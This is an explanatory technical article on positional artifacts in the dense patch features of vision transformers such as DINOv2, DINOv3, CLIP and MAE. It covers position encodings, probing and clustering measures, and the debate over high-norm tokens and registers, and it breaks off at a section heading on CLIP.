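# Position-Embedding Artifacts in Dense Vision Transformer Features

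## How does a vision transformer turn an image into patch features?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and outputs a vector of numbers, called a patch feature, for each one. Dense tasks, which need an answer at every location, use patch features directly. Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel, depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel, and matching pairs up points that show the same thing in two images. Part of each patch feature depends on the patch's position rather than on what it shows. This part recurs across images with different content and is called a positional artifact.

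Vision transformers encode each patch's location by design, because they could not otherwise tell where the patch came from.

### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They applied the transformer, a type of network originally built for machine translation, to image patches with as few changes as possible. Later models mostly keep their layout, so one worked example helps explain them too.

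A vision transformer with a patch size of 14 pixels divides, for example, a 518 by 518 pixel colour photograph into a grid of 37 by 37 patches, 1,369 in all. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. A learned matrix **E** turns these numbers into a vector of length *D*, called the patch's token. *D* is 384 in the Small version of the network, 768 in Base and 1,024 in Large.

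The network then puts one extra token at the front of the sequence. This class token belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. Finally the network adds a position embedding, a vector that stands for a place in the grid, to every token:

$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}_1\mathbf{E};\ \mathbf{x}_2\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}_N\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{pos}$$

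Here **x**₁ to **x**_N are the *N* = 1,369 patches, and **E**_pos is a table with 1,370 rows, one per token. The model adds each row to its token, so from then on the same *D* numbers encode both what a patch looks like and where it is in the image.

### The blocks and the residual stream

The tokens now pass through a stack of *L* blocks, 12 in the Base version. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes every token separately:

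$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation. It subtracts from each token the mean of that token's own numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. MLP is a small two-layer network. MSA is multi-head self-attention, and each of its heads computes

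$$[\mathbf{q},\mathbf{k},\mathbf{v}] = \mathbf{z}\mathbf{U}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top/\sqrt{D_h}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(\mathbf{z}) = A\mathbf{v}$$

A learned matrix **U** maps every token to a query, a key and a value, each of length *D_h*. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is their attention score. The softmax turns each token's scores into weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. These weights form the matrix *A*, which in the example has 1,370 by 1,370 entries, nearly 1.9 million per head. The Base model runs 12 heads in parallel, each with *D_h* = 64, then joins their outputs and projects them back to length 768.

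Both steps add their result to what was already there. The running vector of each token is the residual stream, and writing out the additions shows what it holds at the end:

$$\mathbf{z}_L = \mathbf{z}_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{m}_\ell)$$

where **a**_ℓ and **m**_ℓ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps in block ℓ. The position embedding is part of **z**₀, so it is still a term in this sum after the last block. Later blocks can cancel or amplify it, but nothing in the architecture removes it.

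A final layer normalisation gives the output, **y** = LN(**z**_L). Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied it only to the class token because they wanted a single label per image. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) define it for all tokens in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, as dense tasks require. Removing the class token and returning the other 1,369 rows to their places in the image gives a 37 by 37 map with 768 numbers at each point. The map is 14 times coarser than the photograph along each side, so a segmentation program has to enlarge its output.

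### Why attention needs a position encoding

The attention formula contains no trace of patch order. Let Π be a matrix that shuffles the rows of **z**. The queries, keys and values shuffle in the same way, so the weights become Π*A*Πᵀ, and the output is

$$\Pi A \Pi^\top \Pi \mathbf{v} = \Pi A \mathbf{v}$$

because ΠᵀΠ is the identity. Shuffling the input merely shuffles the output. Layer normalisation and the feed-forward step treat each token separately, so the same holds for the whole stack. If one cut the photograph into its 1,369 pieces and rearranged them like a badly solved jigsaw, a ViT without any position encoding would return exactly the same features in the new order. Two identical patches of blue, one in the sky and one in a swimming pool at the bottom of the picture, would get identical features.

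Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that position information improved image classification only modestly, and that the type of encoding made little difference. They trained Base models with different encodings, then fitted a linear classifier on five labelled ImageNet photographs per category. Accuracy was 61.4% without position information, 64.2% with a learned embedding that numbers the patches from left to right and top to bottom, and 64.0% with either a two-dimensional version or a scheme based on relative distance. They suspected that a grid of only 14 by 14 patches is easy to learn under any scheme. The test covered only whole-image classification, so its results may not apply to tasks that need an answer at every point.

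Masked image modelling, in which a network predicts hidden patches from visible ones, needs position information because every hidden patch enters the network as the same placeholder vector. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* that without position embeddings these placeholders would carry no information about their location. By the argument above, the network would then have to make the same prediction for every hidden patch.

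### Four ways to encode position

A *learned* embedding is the table **E**_pos from the example. Its rows start with no information about the grid, and training adjusts them like any other weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches end up with similar embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column of the image. The table fits only one grid size. A 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches has 16 by 16 positions, so a 37 by 37 grid requires interpolating the table, much as one enlarges a small picture.

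A *sinusoidal* embedding is also a vector that the network adds at the input, but it comes from a fixed formula. For position *p*, channel pair *i* holds the sine and cosine of *p* / 10000^(2*i*/*D*). Early channels oscillate quickly from patch to patch and later ones very slowly, and together they identify the position. On an image grid, half the channels usually encode the row and half the column.

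*Rotary* encoding (RoPE) adds nothing to the tokens. Inside every attention layer it splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the patch's position. Each pair has its own speed of rotation ω. If *R*(θ) is a rotation by θ, the score between a query at position *p* and a key at position *p′* is

$$(R(\omega p)\,\mathbf{q}) \cdot (R(\omega p')\,\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q} \cdot R(\omega(p'-p))\,\mathbf{k}$$

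Rotary encoding is called relative because attention scores depend on position only through the offset *p′* − *p*. The two-dimensional "axial" version rotates some pairs of query and key channels by the patch's row and others by its column.

*ALiBi* (attention with linear biases) is the simplest of the four. It lowers the score between tokens *i* and *j* in proportion to their distance before the softmax:

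$$s_{ij} = \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j - m\, d(i,j)$$

The slope *m* can differ between heads, so that some heads concentrate on close neighbours and others attend to patches further away. ALiBi began as a method for text. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to images by defining *d* as the straight-line distance between two patches, computed as if opposite edges of the image met.

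### The models that recur

Most research on positional artifacts uses the same few networks, which differ more in training than in architecture. Several were trained without human labels.

DINO (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*) uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. They receive different crops of the same image, and each converts its class token into a probability distribution over a fixed set of slots. The loss, −Σ *p*_t log *p*_s, pulls the student's distribution *p*_s towards the teacher's *p*_t. Gradient descent changes only the student, while the teacher's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's.

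That loss applies only to the class token, so it gives patch features no direct target. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021) added one in *iBOT* by hiding some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and training the student to predict the teacher's output at the hidden places. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained *DINOv2* with both losses on 142 million images, finishing with a short phase at 518 by 518 pixels, the size in the worked example. When they left out the patch-level loss, segmentation on the ADE20K benchmark fell from 47.1 to 44.2 mIoU. This score (mean intersection over union) is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over categories, so higher is better.

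Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the recipe to 6.7 billion parameters. They added a third loss, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those from an earlier stage of training. They also replaced the learned embedding with axial rotary encoding. Patch coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, and during training that range is scaled by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. DINOv3 uses 16-pixel patches, so a fair comparison with DINOv2 uses 512-pixel images for DINOv3 and 448-pixel images for DINOv2, which both give 32 by 32 features.

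| Model | Training objective | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Match the teacher's class token across crops | Learned |
| iBOT | DINO's loss, plus predict the teacher's output at hidden patches | Learned |
| DINOv2 | Same two losses, more data, short high-resolution phase | Learned |
| DINOv3 | Same two losses plus Gram anchoring | Rotary |
| MAE | Hide 75% of patches and predict their pixels | Sinusoidal or learned (accounts differ) |
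| CLIP | Match images with their captions | Learned |
| DeiT-III | Predict human-made category labels | Learned |
| EVA-02 | Predict CLIP's patch features at hidden patches | Rotary |
| SAM | MAE first, then supervised segmentation of whatever object a user indicates | Learned |

MAE is the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026) lists its position embeddings as sine-cosine, whereas Pawlowsky and colleagues list them as learned. In both cases the network adds a vector to each patch at the input, so MAE counts here as a model with position embeddings. Some DINOv2 models and all DINOv3 models also have four registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to an image patch. They give the network space for global information, and users discard them at the end along with the class token.

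### How people use the features

Most users leave a vision transformer's weights unchanged after training. The network is then called a frozen backbone. It turns images into features, and any further learning happens in a separate, usually much smaller model. This takes little compute, and it is also a good test of the features, since a small model cannot make up for much that they lack.

The standard test is a linear probe. For segmentation, Oquab and colleagues train a single linear layer that takes one patch feature and outputs one score per category. They apply it to every patch and enlarge the resulting score map to the size of the image. With a Base backbone and the 150 categories of ADE20K, the layer has about 115,000 weights, on top of the backbone's 86 million frozen ones. Siméoni and colleagues report 49.5 mIoU for the largest DINOv2 under this kind of test and 55.9 for DINOv3,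 not far from the 63.0 of the best complete segmentation systems. One can also train a linear probe to predict any other number or category, including a patch's position.

Other uses need no labels at all. Cosine similarity compares two features by their direction and ignores their length:

$$\cos(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{g}) = \frac{\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{f}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Colouring every other patch in an image by its similarity to one chosen patch, such as a dog's ear, gives a similarity map. A simple way to match points between images is to compare the ear patch with every patch of a second photograph and choose the one with the highest similarity.

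K-means clustering sorts features into *K* groups. It starts from *K* centre points, assigns each feature to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups barely change. Pawlowsky and colleagues cluster the patches of individual images. Yu and colleagues cluster patches from many images together, using cosine similarity to measure closeness and 27 groups to match the 27 categories of their main dataset. K-means groups features by whatever makes them differ most, even if that is unrelated to the content of the image.

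Much of the evidence about positional artifacts comes from pictures made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the worked example, PCA subtracts the average from the 1,369 features and finds the three perpendicular directions of greatest variation. Each patch's coordinates along these directions set the amounts of red, green and blue in its square of the picture. Patches with similar features tend to get similar colours, and with a good model, a dog's head appears in one colour and its body in another. Oquab and colleagues run PCA twice. They use the first component to remove the background, then compute new components on the remaining patches of three images of the same kind of object, so that matching parts share a colour.

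The sign of each component in these pictures is arbitrary, and so is the colour channel assigned to it. That gives 48 colourings of the same features, and Siméoni and colleagues say they tried them all and showed the most visually compelling one. A colour therefore means nothing by itself, and only its changes across the image are informative. The pictures also show only three of the 768 directions in the feature space. As Pawlowsky and colleagues warn, a property missing from the first three components may still be present in the features.

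## What patterns repeat in the features of unrelated images?

The main positional artifacts are a fine grid-like texture, bands along the image border, and smooth ramps that run from one side to the other or outward from the centre. One network can have several at once, because each patch feature has hundreds of channels and different channels can carry different patterns.

### Grid-like texture

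In a colour picture of the features, plain areas such as a wall or an even sky often break up into small blocks of contrasting colour, although neighbouring patches there should have almost identical features. Yang and colleagues saw this texture in DINOv2, DeiT-III, CLIP and EVA-02, and Yu and colleagues found block-shaped fragments when they clustered features from DINOv2 and CLIP. When Yang and colleagues passed a video through a vision transformer frame by frame, the blocks kept roughly the same places in the frame even though the scene changed a great deal.

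The repeated pattern changes with depth. Yang and colleagues compared many crops of the same image at several layers of DINOv2 to isolate the part of the features that stays fixed to the grid while the content moves. In the shallow layers, this part is mostly low-frequency, so it changes slowly across many patches. In the deep layers, it is mostly high-frequency and can change sharply from one patch to the next. They saw similar patterns in model sizes from Small to Large.

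Yang and colleagues measured the link between features and position with the maximal information coefficient, which compares one channel with one coordinate, such as the column number. One sorts both into bins and computes their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing by the largest value possible for that number of bins gives a score between 0 and 1, and the coefficient is the highest score over many ways of binning. They took the highest-scoring channel for each coordinate and averaged the two results. Over 100 ImageNet photographs, DINOv2 scored 0.44, DeiT-III 0.34 and CLIP 0.11.

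These numbers are only rough indicators, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Photographs have their own layouts, with sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so even perfectly clean features would score above zero. The coefficient can also miss a fine texture. In a checkerboard, every row and column has about as many high values as low ones, so knowing the row or the column alone does not help predict the value. CLIP can therefore score low and still have a visible texture.

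### Bands along the border

In some models, the features of the outermost patches differ from those of other patches, regardless of what the patches show. When Yu and colleagues clustered features from DINOv3-Large, strips along the top and bottom of many images formed their own clusters, which were labelled "ceiling" and "floor" in scenes that had neither.

Blank images help rule out content as the cause. In *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026), nearly half of the patch tokens chosen by a selection procedure came from the left and right edges of the image. The procedure still favored these edges when the inputs were pure white, pure black or random noise. The paper attributes this to the network receiving the patches as one long sequence, row by row, and using the ends of each row to keep track of the two-dimensional layout. The experiment is consistent with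 that explanation but does not test it.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, compared how accurately a patch's position can be predicted at the border and in the interior of an image. They studied four models with rotary encoding and shuffled each image's patches while leaving the position signal in place, so that position could not be inferred from content. They then trained linear probes to predict a patch's row and column on a 14 by 14 grid, where chance accuracy is 7%. After four of the twelve blocks, the probes were correct for 95–100% of border patches and 14–56% of interior patches.

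### Ramps

In a ramp, the value of a feature rises steadily across the image, so patches on the left of one picture resemble patches on the left of any other. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, found this effect in DINOv3 while building a method that segments an object from a single marked example. They averaged the features of the marked object and compared this average with every patch of a second image. The true matches scored high, but so did patches at the object's location in the first image, typically where the second image had only plain background. PCA on the features of noise and flat textures also gave a stable positional pattern. The false matches were much weaker in DINOv2.

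They are not absent there, however. Pawlowsky and colleagues looked for ramps in the features of many models with a linear probe. Their main example is the Small version of DINOv2 with registers, DINOv2-S, which has 384 channels. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run an image through the frozen network and keep the patch features.
2. Give every patch a target between 0 and 1 that depends only on its place. The targets form a ramp from left to right, from top to bottom, along the diagonal, or outward from the centre.
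3. Pick about 2.5% of the patches at random and fit a linear model that predicts their targets from their features.
4. Apply the model to the remaining patches and score its predictions.
5. Repeat this six times per image with different random patches, and average over 100 images.

Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted such probes to single channels and to all channels together. For an overall score, they fitted a probe to predict the horizontal and vertical coordinates jointly.

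The sample in step 3 contains only about 60 patches, which is 2.5% of the 2,500 patches of 14 pixels in a 700-pixel image. A probe on 384 channels has far more weights than examples and can usually fit those 60 patches perfectly, whatever the target, so only its predictions for the held-out patches count as evidence.

The score for those predictions is the coefficient of determination, *R*². If *y*ᵢ is the target for held-out patch *i*, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average target, then

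$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe can score below 0 because it learned its weights on other patches. If its predictions vary as widely as the ramp but are unrelated to it, the mean squared error is twice the variance of the targets, and *R*² is about −1. A negative score means that what the probe learned did not carry over to the patches it was tested on. Pawlowsky and colleagues point out that it does not mean the features run opposite to the ramp.

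#### Choosing images without a top or a bottom

Ordinary photographs are unsuitable for this test because a probe that recognises sky could predict that a patch is near the top without any positional artifact. Pawlowsky and colleagues therefore used 100 electron micrographs of materials such as powders, fibres and nanowires, choosing categories that look much the same across the image and have no preferred direction. They repeated the test on 100 photographs of everyday textures and 100 images of white noise. The noise has no content, but some textures have gradients of colour, contrast or depth that a probe could use.

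The table gives the results for DINOv2-S. A ramp from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so one can convert each score into a typical error as a fraction of the image's width or height. The last column gives the score after Pawlowsky and colleagues set the four most ramp-like channels to zero.

| Images | *R*² | Typical error | *R*² without four channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micrographs | 0.86 | 11% | 0.84 |
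| Textures | 0.70 | 16% | 0.67 |
| White noise | 0.89 | 10% | 0.88 |

So about 60 patches are enough to learn to locate the others to within roughly a tenth of the image, even in pure noise. Textures score lowest, although they are the set where real gradients could help locate patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that the bias is stronger, or less mixed with genuine content, in images unlike the training data.

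Some single channels are almost pure diagonal or radial ramps, and the same channels have this pattern in a satellite image and in a micrograph of a nickel alloy. These channels are only part of the problem, since the other 380 together contain nearly as much information about position (last column of the table).

#### Checking the probe

Pawlowsky and colleagues tested several other possible causes of a high score. Held-out patches often lie close to sampled ones, so a probe might only be interpolating between neighbours, but keeping whole regions of the image out of the sample made little difference. Regularising the probe also made little difference, and a small non-linear network gave the same trends. When they replaced the ramp with random numbers, every model they tried scored low, which suggests that the method does not produce high scores by itself.

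The random target cannot rule out a real gradient in the image, such as uneven lighting across a micrograph. A transfer test handles this better. Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted a probe on one micrograph and applied it to other images without refitting. The probe scored 0.80 on held-out patches of the original micrograph, 0.59 on another micrograph, and 0.49 on a texture photograph.

Accidental lighting would not line up between unrelated images, so the scores of 0.59 and 0.49 are good evidence for a shared positional pattern. The probe's typical error is still about a fifth of the image. The drop from 0.80 means some of what the probe learned was specific to the first image. That part could be real content or a positional pattern that shifts with content. A ramp with the same shape but a slightly different starting value would also lower *R*², which counts a constant offset as error.

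The probe detects only patterns that a linear model can turn into a ramp. For example, a band that marks the left and right edges in the same way has zero correlation with a left-to-right ramp, even though the band depends on position. Conversely, Yang and colleagues saw very few artifacts in pictures of DINO and MAE features, but Pawlowsky and colleagues could recover ramps from both.

### Measures that assume no shape

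Clustering can help find positional patterns of any shape. If features depend only on content, and content can appear anywhere, each cluster's members should be spread over the whole image. Two measures test this.

Yu and colleagues use *normalised mutual information* between location and cluster. Let *P* be the location of a pixel, *C* the cluster it falls into, and ℙ the frequencies over a whole dataset. Then

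$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(P;C)}{H(C)}, \qquad I(P;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid P)$$

where *H*(*C*) = −Σ ℙ(*c*) log ℙ(*c*) is the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how uncertain one is about the cluster of a random pixel. *H*(*C* | *P*) is the same entropy among the pixels at a single location, averaged over all locations. If every cluster is equally common at every location, the score is 0. If one cluster always covers the left half of the image and another the right half, location determines the cluster completely and the score is 1.

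Natural images never score exactly 0, because people tend to be near the centre and sky near the top. Yu and colleagues therefore use the score of the human-made labels as a baseline. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence of an effect from the network. They chose the COCO-Stuff dataset for their main tests because its labels depend less on location than those of other common benchmarks.

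The other measure is the *entropy of patch locations* within a single cluster:

$$H(P \mid c) = -\sum_p \mathbb{P}(p \mid c)\,\log_2 \mathbb{P}(p \mid c)$$

In *Franca*, a paper on an open vision model based on the DINOv2 recipe, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) sorted patches from COCO photographs into 65,000 clusters and computed the entropy of the patch positions in each. On a 37 by 37 grid, this entropy is log₂ 1,369, or about 10.4 bits, for a cluster spread evenly over the grid, at most 5.2 bits for one confined to the bottom row, and 0 for one that occurs at a single location. DINOv2 had many low-entropy clusters, whose patches repeatedly appeared at the same place in different images.

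The two measures are closely related, since

$$I(P;C) = H(P) - \sum_c \mathbb{P}(c)\,H(P \mid c)$$

Low entropy within clusters and high mutual information are therefore the same finding, as long as each cluster is weighted by its size. Entropy also shows which clusters are tied to a location. But a small cluster always has low entropy. A cluster of 16 patches, for example, cannot have more than 4 bits, however freely its content moves around. A low value therefore means little unless it is compared with the value for other features clustered in the same way.

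### Why colour pictures can mislead

Plotting the first three principal components as colours is the quickest way to spot any of these patterns, but it is a poor guide to how strong a pattern is. PCA ranks directions by variance, so whether a ramp appears depends on what else varies in the image. Suppose a ramp has a variance of 4, and the content of a photograph varies along four other perpendicular directions with variances of 10, 8, 6 and 5. All three colours then show content, and the ramp is invisible. In a uniform micrograph, the content might have variances of only 2, 1 and 1. The ramp then becomes the first component and dominates the picture, although its variance is still 4.

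Pawlowsky and colleagues compared pictures of dogs, satellite images and electron micrographs, and found that the positional patterns became more prominent as the images became less like ordinary photographs. They attribute this to the features varying less on unfamiliar images, so that position accounts for more of the variance.

A few extreme patches can instead make a ramp hard to see, because the remaining patches then share a narrow range of colours. In the pictures that Venkataramanan and colleagues made from DINOv2, the components highlighted a few scattered, high-variance patches and did not cover the object.

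Preprocessing also affects how strong the ramps look. Pawlowsky and colleagues made the same pictures from the raw features and from features rescaled to zero mean and unit standard deviation in every channel. The ramps looked weaker after rescaling, but they were still in the features, where a classifier or clustering algorithm could pick them up.

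## Do position embeddings cause the patterns?

In networks that add a position embedding at the input, the embedding is the source of the patterns that stay fixed to the patch grid. The embedding alone is not enough to produce them, because some networks with the same kind of embedding show almost no ramps. It also does not explain high-norm tokens, which are abnormally long patch feature vectors, usually in plain background areas. These are easy to confuse with positional artifacts because both disturb areas where the features should be nearly uniform.

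### Three tests of the embedding

Yang and colleagues first gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, so that only the position embeddings differed between patches. The output showed much the same pattern as the features of ordinary photographs. When they compared the features of a cat photograph with those of the blank input at every layer, the artifacts looked very similar.

The blank input contains no cat, so the cat cannot cause the pattern. But any variation across the output of a blank image has to come from the embeddings, so that part of the result was certain in advance. The evidence is the pattern's resemblance to the cat's features, which Yang and colleagues judged by eye.

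Results from blank images call for caution because these images are far from the training data, and the network may process them unusually. A pattern that fills the PCA picture of a blank image could also be a minor part of a photograph's features. The transfer test of Pawlowsky and colleagues helps with the first problem because it revealed a shared positional pattern in real images.

Yang and colleagues also examined a DINOv2 trained without position embeddings, and its feature maps did not show the artifacts. This network has no information about the grid, so it cannot produce a pattern tied to the grid. The blocky texture in photographs also disappeared, which is more informative because it shows that patch content and attention alone do not produce that texture.

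However, the two networks differ in more than the embedding. Without position information, DINOv2 has to make the same prediction for every hidden patch during training. It therefore learns different features, which could explain some of the improvement in the pictures.

The video test uses real images and an unmodified network, which avoids both problems. Since the blocks kept their places as the scene changed, content is an unlikely cause. This test cannot single out the embedding, since anything tied to the grid would behave the same way. Successive frames also share some layout, such as ground at the bottom. The no-embedding test addresses the first limitation and the zero-input test addresses the second, so the evidence that position embeddings cause the patterns in DINOv2 is strong overall.

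### Why the embedding is not enough

If position embeddings always led to ramps, every network with one would show them. Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted their ramp probe to many networks, and the table gives *R*² for seven that add a position embedding at the input.

| Model | Training | Micrographs | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (Base) | Self-supervised | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DINO (Base) | Self-supervised | 0.71 | 0.52 |
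| MAE (Base) | Predict hidden patches | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAM | MAE, then segmentation | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| DeiT (Base) | Category labels | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| CLIP (Base) | Captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| ViT (Base) | Category labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

The three networks trained only with labels or captions have almost no ramps, although they received position information the same way the others did. The embedding supplies the signal, and the training objective affects how much of it a linear model can recover from the output.

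Pawlowsky and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why self-supervised training preserves position. One possibility is that a loss on individual patches encourages the network to encode location. That would fit DINOv2, MAE and SAM, but DINO scores 0.71 even though its loss applies only to the class token.

Features with a low ramp score can still contain artifacts. CLIP, for example, scores near zero here but has a visible texture. Yang and colleagues found artifacts of varying strength with every type of position encoding they examined, but say the fundamental reason remains unclear.

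### High-norm tokens

The main alternative explanation comes from Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They measured the length of the patch features output by DINOv2-giant, a 40-block network. Most had a length between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. They call these tokens outliers.

The outliers separate from the other tokens around block 15 and appear only after about a third of the training run. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only Large, Huge and giant had them. Outliers also tend to occur in redundant parts of the image, where the input patches are unusually similar to their four neighbours.

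Darcet and colleagues then used linear probes to test what information the outliers contain. A probe that predicts a patch's position was correct for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of outliers. Its average error was 0.79 patches for normal tokens and 5.09 for outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch.

Outlier tokens, however, held more information about the whole image than normal tokens did. Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier on one randomly chosen token per image, either an outlier or a normal token. On a dataset of aircraft models, accuracy was 79.1% with an outlier and 17.1% with a normal token. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 69.0% against 65.8%.

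They concluded that large networks trained for long enough store global information in redundant patches and lose the local information there. They tested this by adding registers and retraining. The outliers disappeared from the patch features of DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III, and in DINOv2 the registers had the large norms instead. This is strong evidence because the change targeted the proposed cause and had the predicted effect.

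*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the probes on more networks. It defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each network, so even a network without abnormal norms, such as DINOv2-S, has outliers. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Position, normal | Position, outlier | Image class, normal | Image class, outlier |
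|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| DeiT-III (Medium) | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP (Base) | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |

Outlier tokens contain global information in all three networks with abnormal norms, but their loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-giant. In DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, even normal tokens contain little information about their position, which agrees with the low ramp scores of networks trained with labels or captions.

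Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that model size poorly predicts high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP-Base has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge. DeiT-III Small has them too, while DINOv2 Small and Base do not. Darcet and colleagues had seen outliers in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, but could not determine which aspects of training produce them.

### How outliers form

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in OpenCLIP-Base to the feed-forward step of one block. Fewer than ten neurons (single channels inside that step) were consistently very active at the outliers, and they were active at all outliers in an image, regardless of position.

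Jiang and colleagues tested whether these neurons cause the outliers. They copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became the outlier and the others returned to normal. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. They could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart, or move them out of the image into an extra token that was not used in training.

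When Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off without giving the outliers another location, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%. The network therefore depends on the outliers, but they can be almost anywhere. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are left over from the position embedding, which the experiment did not change. The experiment does not show why the neurons become active at some patches and not others, and Jiang and colleagues list position encodings among the possible contributors.

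In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) accept that high-norm tokens exist but dispute that they hold global information. Across 500 photographs, the outliers of DINOv2-giant had an average norm of 434, compared with 57.6 for other patches. Outliers in the same image were on average 3.1 degrees apart, compared with 72.8 degrees for all patches. The average outlier directions of different images differed by only 5.5 degrees. Wang and colleagues concluded that these tokens contain almost no information about the input.

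Wang and colleagues attribute the direction the outliers share to the network's weights. A vector multiplied many times by the same matrix turns towards one dominant direction, and it grows if the matrix stretches that direction. They approximated each block by a matrix, multiplied these matrices together, and calculated which output direction the product amplifies most. From about block 20 onwards, this direction was very close to that of the real outliers. The calculation uses no image, so it explains the outliers' direction but not their location.

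The small angles do not rule out global information. At a length of 434, an angle of 5.5 degrees corresponds to a distance of about 42, nearly three quarters of the length of an ordinary patch feature. A linear classifier can ignore the large shared part and use these differences, which would explain why outliers work well in the probes.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) raises further doubt about what outliers store. The study used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each token as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and had a vision-language model describe the patches where each direction was strongest. The directions from registers grouped into high-level categories, while those from outliers mostly concerned background and texture. But outliers usually lie on plain background, so their descriptions would mention background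 whatever the tokens stored. The study found a similar organisation after projecting the activations into CLIP's feature space, but the classification probes are more direct evidence.

### Comparing the two explanations

High norms cannot account for all the patterns, because some networks have positional artifacts without them. Yang et al. saw the artifacts in Small and Base versions of DINOv2, where Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. found no abnormal norms. Yang et al. also saw weak artifacts in DINOv2 with registers, and Pawlowsky et al. probed for ramps in a DINOv2-S that also has registers.

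Darcet and colleagues provide the best evidence, although they were checking that registers do no harm. They trained probes to predict patch position in a DINOv2 without registers and in one with four, excluding the high-norm tokens. Accuracy was 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with them. Registers remove the outliers but leave the position information in the other patches almost unchanged.

The position embedding cannot explain all the patterns either. In DINOv2-giant, outlier tokens contain much less information about their position than other tokens do, whereas they would contain more if they were unusually strong traces of the embedding.

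The embedding can still affect where outliers appear. Darcet and colleagues mapped how often each grid position held an outlier in the official DINOv2 and found vertical stripes. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens had a high norm, compared with an average of about 2% across the grid.

Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to how the training code resized the position embeddings for small crops. It shrank the table of embeddings from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 without smoothing it first. The gradients that reach the table through this operation have a similar striped pattern, so training adjusted some columns more than others. Training with smoothing removed the stripes and changed where the outliers appeared, but the outliers remained.

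After this correction, outliers were still more common near the border. Darcet and colleagues suggest this is because people put objects in the middle of their photographs, which leaves redundant background at the edges. A direct effect of position would produce the same map, so the map alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Registers also don't fix another problem, which has little to do with position. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) tests whether the patch most similar to the class token lies within the box around the main object. In a ViT trained on labels, it did in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. DINO scored only 45.3% despite having no high-norm tokens. Shi and colleagues conclude that global information spreads into background patches because training rewards only a correct answer for the whole image.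 They call the affected background patches artifacts, but their measure depends on where the object is and does not test for a pattern fixed to the grid.

### CLIP as an unresolved case

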